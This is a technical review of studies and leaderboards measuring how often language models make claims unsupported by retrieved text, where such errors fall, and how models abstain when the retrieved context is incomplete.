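| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
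| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

In programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions, which has little to do with retrieved text. Without programming, the averages are 30.6% and 45.7%, and the gap between the models roughly doubles.

Most of the errors were claims that the cited source didn't support, rather than invented references. On the research questions, the source didn't contain what the model attributed to it for 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's. Bad references affected 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model could therefore find the right paper but generate details about it without access to the full text.

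Search helped a great deal in some subjects, cutting Opus 4.5's rate on research questions from 84.0% to 29.6%. In law, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

These rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use, because the researchers aimed to write hard questions. The judge compared claims with the cited sources rather than with the text the search had given the model. On about 120 claims from ten replies, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported the content, while humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

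Four in five of the legal questions come from the Stanford study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. In 2024, they found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial products built for lawyers. Those rates aren't directly comparable with the 33.0% and 35.6% in HalluHard, because they count answers and include plain legal errors, while HalluHard's count claims from general models that search the open web. The HalluHard rates therefore don't show how today's legal products would score or whether they have improved.

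*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports 80,482 judgements by 18 medical experts on answers to 200 medical questions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages. The experts rated 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers as factual when it had no passages and 62.0% when it had them. For Llama, the figures were 39.5% and 38.5%.

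This measures whether answers are true, and retrieval can make an answer less accurate without adding an unsupported statement. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama drew part of its answer from retrieved passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy. In another case, though, GPT-4o did go beyond its source when it called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited had used that dose but hadn't examined whether it was safe.

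This study's closest measure to a grounding rate is the share of references in the answers that matched none of the retrieved passages, which was 11.1% for GPT-4o and 34.5% for Llama. Kim and colleagues checked some of these unmatched references by hand and couldn't confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. A reference from outside the passages is not the same as an unsupported claim, but a reader who trusts the citations couldn't tell where the reference came from.

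### What longer documents do

Developers can now put whole collections of documents into a prompt instead of a few passages. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested how this affects 35 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The documents came from templates filled with facts from a database, so a program could score the answers against the database without a human or a model as judge. The prompts held about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, the shortest being roughly a hundred pages of English.

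Some of Roig's questions can't be answered from the documents, such as ones about people or companies that appear nowhere in them. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that the model answered anyway. The table shows each model at the settings that gave its lowest rate.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
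| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |

Roig's summary gives the best result as 1.19% for the shortest prompts and above 10% for the longest. The two figures come from different models, because GLM 4.5, which had the 1.19% rate, doesn't accept 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next did best at that length. Its rate rose by about half, from 7.04% on the shortest prompts, which is much less than the ninefold difference between the two best results.

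Longer prompts made most models worse. All eleven models tested at both 32,000 and 200,000 tokens had a higher rate at the longer length, though the increase ranged from less than one percentage point to 62. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 of 26 models got worse and seven improved. A developer can't assume that one model will handle long prompts as well as another, even within a family. GLM 4.6 matched Qwen3 Next at the shortest length, but its rate rose sharply at the longest.

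The cause of this pattern is less clear, because longer prompts in this test also contain more documents, and so more names and records that a model could confuse with the one in the question. In RAGTruth, by comparison, only the news summaries had more unsupported spans when the source was longer.

Few ordinary RAG systems would fabricate at the worst of these rates, since they give the model only a handful of passages and most of the questions they receive can be answered. The median model fabricated answers to about 25% of the unanswerable questions at the shortest length. A model can be good at finding facts and still fabricate often when there is no answer to find. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when a single document contained the answer, but in the same setting it fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable ones. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software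 to companies, and tested none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Two public leaderboards

Google built FACTS Grounding, a test in which a model must write a detailed reply from a supplied document. Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, runs the test and withholds some of the questions (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the first version, three language models from different companies judged each reply. The judges first disqualified replies that failed to address the request, then checked whether the document supported the rest (Google DeepMind, 2024).

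These are grounding scores from December 2025, and higher scores are better. Most come from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), but Claude's comes from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% |

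Subtracting a score from 100 doesn't give the share of ungrounded replies, because an evasive reply can also fail. Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable either. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% on the first version, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*. The model's score was lower in December mainly because Google had changed the test.

Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs the other well-known leaderboard. Each model summarises a set of articles, and Vectara's own detector classifies the summaries as faithful or unfaithful to them. In November 2025, Vectara switched to a larger, harder set that it hoped would separate the strongest models. The new set has about 7,700 articles, and the best model had a hallucination rate of 3.3% on the day the set was released, according to the certification company AI CERTs.

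The rate is probably low largely because summarising one article is easier than answering a question from several web pages. It also depends on the detector, since false alarms on 3% of faultless summaries would account for nearly all of the 3.3%. Vectara also hosts a second leaderboard, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which is meant to improve on such detectors. It uses a language model as the judge, given examples of errors marked by people, and covers question answering and data-to-text writing as well as summaries.

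### Whether newer systems do better

Several of these sources compare older and newer systems on the same test, and the newer system sometimes does better and sometimes worse. Oumi found more unsupported answers after Google moved its overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap larger than the margins of error, but GPT-5 scored 33 points above o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

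Roig's results for open-weight models are just as mixed. With the shortest prompts, DeepSeek's lowest fabrication rate fell from 26.49% in V3 to 6.35% in V3.1, while GLM's rose from 1.19% in version 4.5 to 7.04% in 4.6 and 16.27% in 4.7. Fan and colleagues also found a lower average error rate for GPT-5.2 (58.8%) than for GPT-5 (71.8%), but neither model had web search in that comparison, so it doesn't measure how well they keep to retrieved text.

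In the two Gemini comparisons, the newer overviews gave more correct answers, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the part of the FACTS suite that tests internal knowledge, against 63.2% for its predecessor. One possible explanation is that a model with better internal knowledge relies on it more often, and so writes more that is true but absent from the documents, though neither test was designed to check this. Google may also have changed how it selects links in the time between Oumi's two rounds, but that can't explain the FACTS result, where every model gets the same document.

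These results establish no general trend in either direction. The Gemini comparisons show that grounding doesn't automatically improve as answers become more accurate. Comparing recent figures with those for older models doesn't establish a trend either. GPT-4 had unsupported spans in about 4% of its answers to everyday questions in RAGTruth, while 58% of AI Overviews had an unsupported claim. But GPT-4 answered each question from three fixed passages that the annotators could read in full, and the annotators missed many errors.

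None of the studies in the table below marks the unsupported words in the answers it counts, so they give no span density or unsupported word share for systems from 2025 and 2026. The most detailed counts of that kind still describe models from 2023. The table groups the results by unit, and only figures within the same group are even roughly comparable.

| Unit | System and source | Result | Judge | Main weakness |
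|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | AI Overviews, trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | 11.0% unsupported | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Social media and video pages missing |
| | Epic's summaries of patient notes (Yesil Science) | 11.79% flagged | Automated detector | Physicians checked only five summaries |
| | Models with web search, without programming (Fan and colleagues) | 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 45.7% for GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | Deliberately hard questions |
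| **Answers** | AI Overviews, trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | 58.1% with an unsupported claim | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | As above |
| | AI Overviews, factual questions (The Decoder) | 56% of correct answers not fully supported | Oumi | Depends on one company's method |
| | Korean financial service (Cho and colleagues) | 21.9% estimated | Finance experts | Inspected cases may not be representative |
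| | Replies from one document (*The FACTS Leaderboard*) | 26% to 64% failed | Language models | Failures may include evasive replies |
| | Summaries of one article (AI CERTs) | 3.3% for the best model | Vectara's detector | Sensitive to small detector errors |
| | Legal research tools, 2024 (Magesh and colleagues) | 17% to 33% hallucinated | People | Includes legal errors, and the products are old |
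| **Unanswerable questions** | Open-weight models with long documents (Roig) | 1.19% at best with 32,000 tokens, 10.25% with 200,000 | Program with known answers | Different models at the two lengths |
| **References** | Medical answers (Kim and colleagues) | 11.1% for GPT-4o and 34.5% for Llama 3.1 8B from outside the passages | Medical experts | Doesn't measure whether claims have support |

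## Whether errors gather on names, numbers and other specific values

An error rate doesn't show which words in an answer are likely to be wrong. Researchers often suspect names, dates, amounts and other specific values, which have one right answer. If nearly all unsupported words were in these values, a reader could check them and trust the rest.

### Error-prone words and most of the errors

Specific values can be wrong more often than other words without making up most of the errors. Suppose a 100-word answer has 20 words in specific values, of which 30% are unsupported, and 80 other words, of which 10% are unsupported. The answer then has 6 unsupported words in values and 8 elsewhere, because there are four times as many other words.

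Let f be the fraction of words that belong to specific values, a the error rate of those words and b the error rate of all other words. The values' share of the errors is

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

Suppose specific values make up a fraction f of the words in an answer, and a and b are the error rates for values and for other words. Values then account for more than half of the errors only if a/b is greater than (1 − f)/f. If values make up a fifth of the words, they have to be more than four times as error-prone as the rest, and if they make up a third, more than twice. A list of wrong names and dates is therefore weak evidence that errors gather on values, unless it comes with counts of the values that were right and the errors that fell on other words.

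### Biographies written from memory

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, using HalluEntity, a dataset they built from 157 biographies written by a GPT-3.5 model. The model wrote from internal knowledge, with no retrieved text, so the count shows where a model gets facts wrong. This may differ from where a model departs from retrieved documents.

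Other researchers had already split each biography into short factual statements and checked them against the person's Wikipedia page. To find the wrong words, Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o divide the biographies into smaller units, such as a date, a place name or "acting career", and mark each one right or wrong using the results of those checks. They then corrected its work by hand. This produced 18,785 units, averaging 1.63 words each, of which 15% are wrong.

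A language-analysis program then identified which words belonged to "named entities", a category that includes dates and quantities as well as names. The error rate was 18.2% for words outside named entities and often above 30% for words inside them.

Named entities still didn't account for most of the errors. Words outside them made up 73.8% of all words, so 262 of every 1,000 words would belong to named entities. At an error rate of 30%, about 79 of those 262 would be wrong. The other 738 would include about 134 wrong words, so named entities would contain 37% of the errors.

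The paper is inconsistent about these shares, because it also describes named entities as "one-third" of the words. With that figure, their share of the errors rises to 45%. If their error rate is also rounded up from "nearly double" that of other words to exactly double, their share reaches half. Named entities don't account for a clear majority of the errors under any reading of the published figures.

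The same program also sorted the words by part of speech. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Type of word | Words per 1,000 | Error rate | Wrong words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns | 183 | 30.9% | 57 |
| Common nouns | 175 | 33.6% | 59 |
| Prepositions | 151 | 11.7% | 18 |
| Adjectives | 71 | 28.9% | 21 |
| Numbers | 44 | 36.2% | 16 |

Numbers have the highest error rate of the five groups but, because they are rare, the fewest errors. Common nouns are wrong slightly more often than proper nouns, so names don't stand out among words that carry information. Most of the gap between named entities and "other words" therefore seems to come from words such as "in" and "of", which carry no information by themselves. A preposition counts as wrong here only when it belongs to a longer wrong unit.

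The labelling rules also make errors more likely to be marked on specific values. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right and the place is wrong, so only "Ramos Mejia" counts as an error. Where no such comparison was possible, the instructions were to mark only the most informative unit as wrong. This is a sensible way to locate a mistake, but it shifts error labels away from verbs and connecting words. Even under these rules, named entities did not account for most of the errors.

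Names of people had an error rate of 13.4%, lower than the rate for ordinary words. Yeh and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contained the person's name. A RAG system also puts names and figures in the prompt, so these names may be the part of the dataset most relevant to RAG. But repeating the subject's name is easier than choosing the right figure from several in a passage, so the comparison favors RAG.

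The error rate also rose over the course of a sentence, from 9% for the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% for the last six. English sentences often open with a familiar subject and leave new details until the end, so a date may be error-prone because it is a date or because it comes late. Yeh and colleagues report the two patterns separately, and their figures don't show how much one explains the other.

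*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found relatively high error rates for numbers and dates, but it isn't independent confirmation because it analysed errors from the same earlier fact-checking project. It counted every named entity in a false statement as an error, so the false statement "Marianne McAndrew is a singer" would count against her name, although the wrong word is "singer". This may be why people's names had a notable error rate in that analysis but the lowest rate in HalluEntity.

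Qiu and colleagues used these results to design a test for error detectors. They had language models alter correct texts by moving facts from one person or place to another, changing numbers and inventing details. Most of the test's errors concern specific values because its designers chose those kinds of errors, so the test isn't evidence of where models naturally go wrong.

### Answers with retrieved text

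Few published counts break down unsupported spans by type of word, and none has been found for RAG answers. Researchers could make one from RAGTruth, since its answers and marked spans are available and a program can pick out the names, dates and numbers. But Niu and colleagues labelled the spans by how they relate to the source text, so a wrong year and a wrong verb can both be labelled "evident conflict".

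They report that models often mishandled times and attributes when writing business overviews. Times are specific values, but most of the attributes are closer to yes-or-no facts, such as whether a restaurant takes reservations. In the overviews, 17.7% of the marked spans came from empty data fields. An error of this kind, such as stating that a restaurant has no outdoor seating, need not involve a name or number.

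Niu and colleagues illustrate their four categories with eight examples, and only one, an invented happy hour from 4 pm to 7 pm, depends on a wrong value. In another, a news article mentions a couple who divorced in 1968 and the woman's attendance at a Las Vegas premiere in 2006. The model wrote that the couple "later reconciled" and attended the premiere together. It copied both years and the city correctly but invented the reconciliation. Eight examples chosen to explain categories can't show how common each kind of error is, but the reconciliation example shows that checking only the values can miss a serious mistake.

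Itkin found that about half of RAGTruth's spans are five words or fewer. A name, date or amount rarely needs more than five words, so spans that contain only a value probably make up no more than half. Many longer spans will also include a value, as the happy hour example does, and annotators sometimes mark a whole phrase when only a number is wrong.

Errors in Arabic answers have similar lengths. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 answers, has 2,419 marked errors with a median length of six words, and only 8.1% are a single word. Annotators judged these answers by whether they were true, so the figures are again weak evidence about departures from retrieved text.

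Some papers on RAG nevertheless treat the question as settled. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states that factual errors in RAG appear "primarily at the entity level", but gives no count. It later cites Yeh and colleagues for a similar statement. They studied biographies generated without retrieved text, and by their figures, named entities don't account for most of the errors.

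Jia and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It extracts each name, number and noun phrase from the answer and looks for the best-matching stretch of the retrieved text. It then computes three scores:

- how closely the wording matches;
- how similar the meanings are;
- how many numbers the two stretches share, as a fraction of all the different numbers in either.

The weights depend on the type of item extracted. The number score counts for half of the total when the item is a number and a tenth when it is a name. To catch accidental matches, the program also repeats the comparison after small changes, such as stripping punctuation or removing the best-matching evidence. The scores provide training labels for a language model, which learns to copy out an answer and tag the unsupported entities.

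With Llama 2 13B as the trained model, the detector gave a faulty RAGTruth answer a worse score than a faultless one 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the best rival. This shows that checking entities is a good way to find faulty answers, but not that most errors are in entities. The detector also checks noun phrases, which cover much of any answer, and an answer with a wrong name may have other faults as well. When the task was to tell unsupported entities from supported ones, the detector's figure fell to 78.3%.

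The paper's example shows how hard it can be to assign an error to a particular word. A question asks which of two mountains is taller, and the retrieved text gives 7,821 metres for Masherbrum and 7,823 metres for Khunyang Chhish. The model answers that Masherbrum is taller and gives both heights correctly. The detector tags "Masherbrum" and "7821 m" as unsupported, although that height is correct. Replacing "taller" with "shorter" would correct the answer, and so would swapping the mountains and their heights. The error is in the comparison, and whether it counts as a wrong value depends on which words the checker marks.

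In RAGTruth's ultrasound answer, the model similarly took a range of weeks from the passage and attached it to the wrong advice. Studies of models' internal workings also treat unsupported values as a recognisable kind of error. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes internal features that respond to ungrounded numbers and names, though these features don't show how common the errors are.

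### When the labels cover only entities

The largest dataset on wrong names and dates can't be used to tell whether unsupported spans gather on such details. Like the biographies, its roughly 25,000 labelled answers had no retrieved text, and the labels depend on whether a statement is true. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used it to train small classifiers on a model's internal state, with the aim of flagging errors while the model is still writing.

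The researchers ended each long-form question with a request for as many specifics as possible, such as names, numbers, places and dates. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then checked the answers by searching the web. It was told to verify people, organisations, locations, dates, events, quantities and citations, and to extract only the minimal words for each. Almost every labelled error in the dataset is a specific value because the model was told to look for little else. During training, all words outside the extracted entities counted as correct.

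That choice suits Obeso and colleagues' purpose. A name has clear boundaries, so a program can judge it as soon as the model has written it, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. They acknowledge that many factual errors are false relationships between real things, with no single invented entity to mark.

Such errors turned up in their data despite the instructions. The median extracted span was five tokens long, but one contained the whole claim that Senator Henry Jackson's opposition had kept the Senate from ratifying something. The Senate and the senator are both real, so the labeller could mark the claim as doubtful only by extracting most of a clause.

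The labels also overstate how often specific values are wrong. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude couldn't verify it, and they instructed Claude to be especially sceptical of obscure details. In a test with 904 errors inserted into reworded Wikipedia text, Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At that rate, a model that made no mistakes would appear to get about one specific value in six wrong. A person who independently checked a sample of 50 ordinary spans agreed with Claude's labels 84% of the time.

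### Why a specific value might go wrong

Researchers have several reasons to expect errors in specific values, even if nobody has counted them in RAG answers. Each reason leads to a prediction that existing data can partly test.

**Many plausible alternatives.** When a model is about to write a number, several continuations may fit the sentence equally well. One can measure this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

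H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. Suppose a model without the policy document is about to state the length of a free trial, and gives 7, 14, 30 and 60 a probability of 25% each. The entropy is 2 bits. Once it has written "14", it might give "days" a probability of 97% and three alternatives 1% each, and the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. The model has made its risky choice at the number, and the next word follows almost automatically.

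Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recomputed token probabilities for answers from the four open models in the RAGTruth corpus and compared the entropy of unsupported and supported tokens. The first token of an unsupported span had higher entropy than a supported token nearly 80% of the time. For later tokens in the span, the figure was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Since the median span was six to eight tokens long, a detector that averages entropy over a whole span mixes one informative token with several that carry little information.

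The finding fits the idea that a model makes an error at one point and then continues fluently. It doesn't show that the error usually starts at a name or number, because Snel and Oh grouped all kinds of span together, and a span's first token might instead begin an invented sentence of advice. They also compared the first tokens of unsupported spans with supported tokens of every kind, so supported names and phrases may begin with similar uncertainty. The signal varied widely between answers.

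The location of the uncertain token also depends on where the annotator starts the span. Obeso and colleagues give the example "born in 2002", in which only the final digits may be wrong. If an annotator marks the whole phrase, the span starts with the token "born", which could be correct.

HalluEntity tests the explanation more directly and provides evidence against it. Yeh and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to measure the entropy of the words in the biographies. At the best threshold, entropy caught 86% of the wrong units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were wrong, barely more than the 15% in the whole dataset. Methods of this kind often gave high scores to correct names too, including the film title *A Bronx Tale*. A model with many alternatives is uncertain but often still picks the right one. However, Llama hadn't written the biographies, so its uncertainty may differ from that of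 the model that did.

**Weakly learned facts.** An obscure person's birthday appears far less often in training data than the word "born", so a model might learn the date poorly. If so, errors should become more common as facts become rarer. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with hospital discharge summaries in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to assign medical terms their codes from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary, and counted codes that didn't exist in the current US edition.

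Without retrieval, 10.9% to 19.3% of the codes were invalid, depending on the model and the set-up. Rarer medical concepts were barely more likely to produce invalid codes. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its share of invalid codes was −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation.

This counts against the explanation, but not strongly. Born and colleagues estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, which may not reflect how often the models saw each code in training, since even a common disease may rarely appear next to its code. A few very common concepts can also dominate an ordinary correlation and hide a trend among the rare ones. A long numerical code is an unusual value, so the result may not hold for names and dates in prose.

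In the same experiment, invalid codes almost disappeared when the models had to choose from five retrieved candidates for each term, with one each for the two Claude models and none for GPT-5.2. But the models often chose a valid code that was wrong. When Opus extracted terms and wrote codes from memory, 68.5% of its annotations were correct. With retrieval, that share fell to 20.4%, and Opus also found fewer of the right annotations. Supplying values in the prompt can stop a model from inventing them, but it doesn't ensure that the model picks the right one. In a RAG answer, the same kind of error would be giving the wrong weeks in the ultrasound advice.

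Any change to a specific value is an error. A writer can change "a large building" to "a big building" without harm, but can't change a 14-day trial to a 15-day one. A miscopied value contradicts the source, so if miscopying were the main problem, most unsupported text would contradict the source.

Yamada and Arase, however, found that conflicts account for only 7.5% of the unsupported characters in RAGTruth's question-answering test set and about a third of those in its summaries. The larger share in summaries makes sense if rewording is risky, because summarising is mostly rewording. But in both tasks, baseless text accounts for more characters than conflicts do. Neither figure gives the share of miscopied values, because character counts understate short errors such as a wrong digit, and the conflicts also include wrong verbs and adjectives.

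Ordinary words can be hard to paraphrase too. In RAGTruth, a summary of trademark law replaced "disparaging" with "disqualified", and Yu and colleagues objected when an "easy" route became a "common" one. These errors may differ from wrong numbers mainly in that readers are slower to notice them.

A model that has to give more names and dates has more chances to get them wrong. RAGTruth's prompt for business overviews asked the model to include details, and these overviews were more than twice as likely to contain an unsupported span as answers in the other two tasks. But the overviews also differed in source data and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for detail. That would require giving the same model the same questions with and without the request.

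Asking for detail can also change where errors fall without making the model less reliable. At HalluEntity's error rates of 30% for named entities and 18.2% for other words, named entities account for most of the errors once they make up more than 38% of the text. They could exceed that share in a dense list of dates and citations, but probably not in an explanation in plain prose.

### Errors that are easy to check

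All of these explanations assume that specific values really are more error-prone. Another possibility is that people notice those errors more easily. An annotator can check a birth year against the source in seconds, but judging whether an actor was "widely admired" requires reading the whole article and deciding how much praise is enough. If vague errors often escape notice, names and numbers will be overrepresented among the marked errors, even if the model makes errors at the same rate on everything.

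The re-annotation of RAGTruth by Yu and colleagues supports this. Unsupported generalisations were the largest group of errors they added, and together with inferences stated as fact they made up 1,988 of the 3,540 added spans. Their figures imply about 1,700 original spans, so these two groups make up at least 38% of the new total, even if every original span was a wrong value. Wrong values could make up more than half of the total only if they were at least 63% of the original spans, even assuming that all the other added spans were wrong values. The lengths of RAGTruth's spans make that unlikely.

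Ease of checking can't be the only explanation, because about a quarter of the added spans were numerical or logical errors, such as a wrong count of sick passengers, and the first annotators had missed those too. The added spans also aren't a random sample of model errors, since they include only what one group of annotators missed. Yu and colleagues applied a strict standard, and a reader who accepted most of the generalisations would be left with a larger share of wrong values. Whether errors gather on specific values therefore depends partly on what counts as unsupported.

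Automated checking can also bias the count in the opposite direction. Yamada and Arase's detector misses most contradictions, so counting the errors it marks would probably understate how often specific values are wrong. For a fair count, annotators would judge every claim in a set of RAG answers, including the vague ones, and record whether each contained a specific value. Comparing the error rates of claims with and without specific values would also leave out words like "of".

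A reader with little time can still reasonably start by checking specific values. In HalluEntity, named entities made up 26% of all words but 37% of the wrong ones, with an error rate of 30%. Someone who checked only those words would find more errors per word than by checking at random, but would miss 63% of the wrong words. Specific values are also quick to look up, and some, such as the dose of a medicine, can do serious harm if wrong.

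## What models do when the retrieved text is incomplete

A search often returns passages that are on the right subject but lack part of the answer. The model can point out the gap or fill it, and which it does depends heavily on its instructions.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if it allows a plausible answer, meaning one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The answer needn't be true, so a passage altered to put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid is still sufficient for a question about where the tower is. Judging sufficiency doesn't require an answer to compare against, so a program can check the text before the model writes anything.

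The definition allows inference, but only from connections stated in the text. For example, a reader can infer that Bob was born in New York from the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there, but not from the fact that his mother was born there.

In an invented example, the retrieved text covers the career of Ines Holm, an astronomer who joined an observatory in 1962, became its director in 1979 and retired in 1994. A user asks when she was born and when she became director. The model can respond in at least four ways.

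| Response | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Abstention | The documents do not answer this question. |
| Partial answer that names the gap | Holm became director in 1979. The documents do not give her year of birth. |
| Gap filling from internal knowledge | Holm was born in 1931 and became director in 1979. |
| Guess | Holm was born in 1929 and became director in 1979. |

In the third row, the model learned the year in training. In the fourth, it calculated the year by assuming that people retire at 65. If the text had stated that she retired on her 65th birthday, the same calculation would have been a supported inference. Without that detail, the birth year is a baseless span in both answers, and the wording doesn't show which year came from training and which from an assumption.

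Full abstention is also flawed here, because it withholds the 1979 date the user asked for. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), a test for systems that may see only some of an organisation's files, treats the partial answer as a separate kind of success for this reason. A test that rewards only abstention can't distinguish a useful partial answer from one that is presented as complete, and rewarding only answer quality encourages overclaiming.

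### Google's study from 2024

Joren and colleagues labeled questions in bulk by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, the definition and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult question-text pairs. Checking whether the text contained the known correct answer matched the human labels on 81%.

On those 115 pairs, people had judged the text sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52. The models then answered as follows.

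| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

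Every model abstained on at least half of the questions that couldn't be answered from the text. Of the questions they did answer, GPT-4o got 12 of 20 right, but Gemini got only 5 of 26.

On three larger question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think internal knowledge explains most of these correct answers, but they list other explanations. A model has a 50% chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, and it may happen to interpret an ambiguous question as intended. Some answers combine the text with internal knowledge. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to take the name from the text and recall the role.

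The study also reports that retrieval made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Those figures include questions that the text answers, so even an ideal model would abstain less with the text. Measuring how retrieval affects abstention on unanswerable questions requires counting those questions separately.

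In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) let models search the wiki for the computer game *Minecraft* as it stood in March 2025 and asked them 300 questions about features documented later. Averaged over 40 set-ups of 27 models, the models reported lacking the answer to 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and 56.4% with it. Retrieval helped here, perhaps because the passages showed what the documentation covered.

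Letting models request up to two more rounds of passages reversed part of the gain. The share fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model correctly declined to answer a question about an unfamiliar creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

### Tests with a missing answer

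*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer and damaged either the question or the text, for example by removing a necessary fact, adding a contradiction or making a name ambiguous. The prompt let the model answer or give one of several refusal codes, and a refusal counted only if its code matched the type of damage. The best score was 73.0% with a single document, from Claude Sonnet 4, and 47.4% with several documents, from DeepSeek-R1.

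These scores understate how often models decline, because a model can refuse but give the wrong reason. With a single document, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time, but it picked the right reason for just 54.1% of its refusals. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Missing information was among the easiest defects to recognise, and models often gave it as the reason when the real problem was something else. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models can't notice a missing fact.

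Commercial products don't give the model a list of refusal codes. In their August 2026 test, Do Rosario and colleagues asked 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, three times each. The test also included 982 questions whose answers were in the documents.

| Product | Missing-answer trials answered (of 54) | Of those, correct | Declined, all questions | Correct, all questions |
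|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 9 | 6 | 11.1% | 86.6% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 12 | 6 | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 53 | 33 | 0.2% | 96.8% |

The first two products differ by only one answered question out of 18, so the test can't rank them. Google's result is clearly different, and the instructions don't explain why. OpenAI's product received the same instructions as Google's, and CustomGPT.ai's, through an oversight, received no wording for declining to answer.

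The search stage may explain part of it. When CustomGPT.ai refused questions that the documents did answer, its search had returned no sources in 89% of cases. Google's search attached passages to nearly every request. A model with no passages has an obvious reason to decline, but a model with five related passages must work out that none of them contains the answer.

Judging whether retrieved text is sufficient is difficult because relevant text resembles sufficient text. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) reports that counting the words a question shares with a passage separates answerable from unrelated questions almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993 where 0.5 is chance. When people write the unanswerable question about the passage itself, the score drops to 0.573. *IRB* (2026), a study of automatically generated tests, found that some models detected a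 false premise from internal knowledge but tended to attempt an answer anyway once they had retrieved text.

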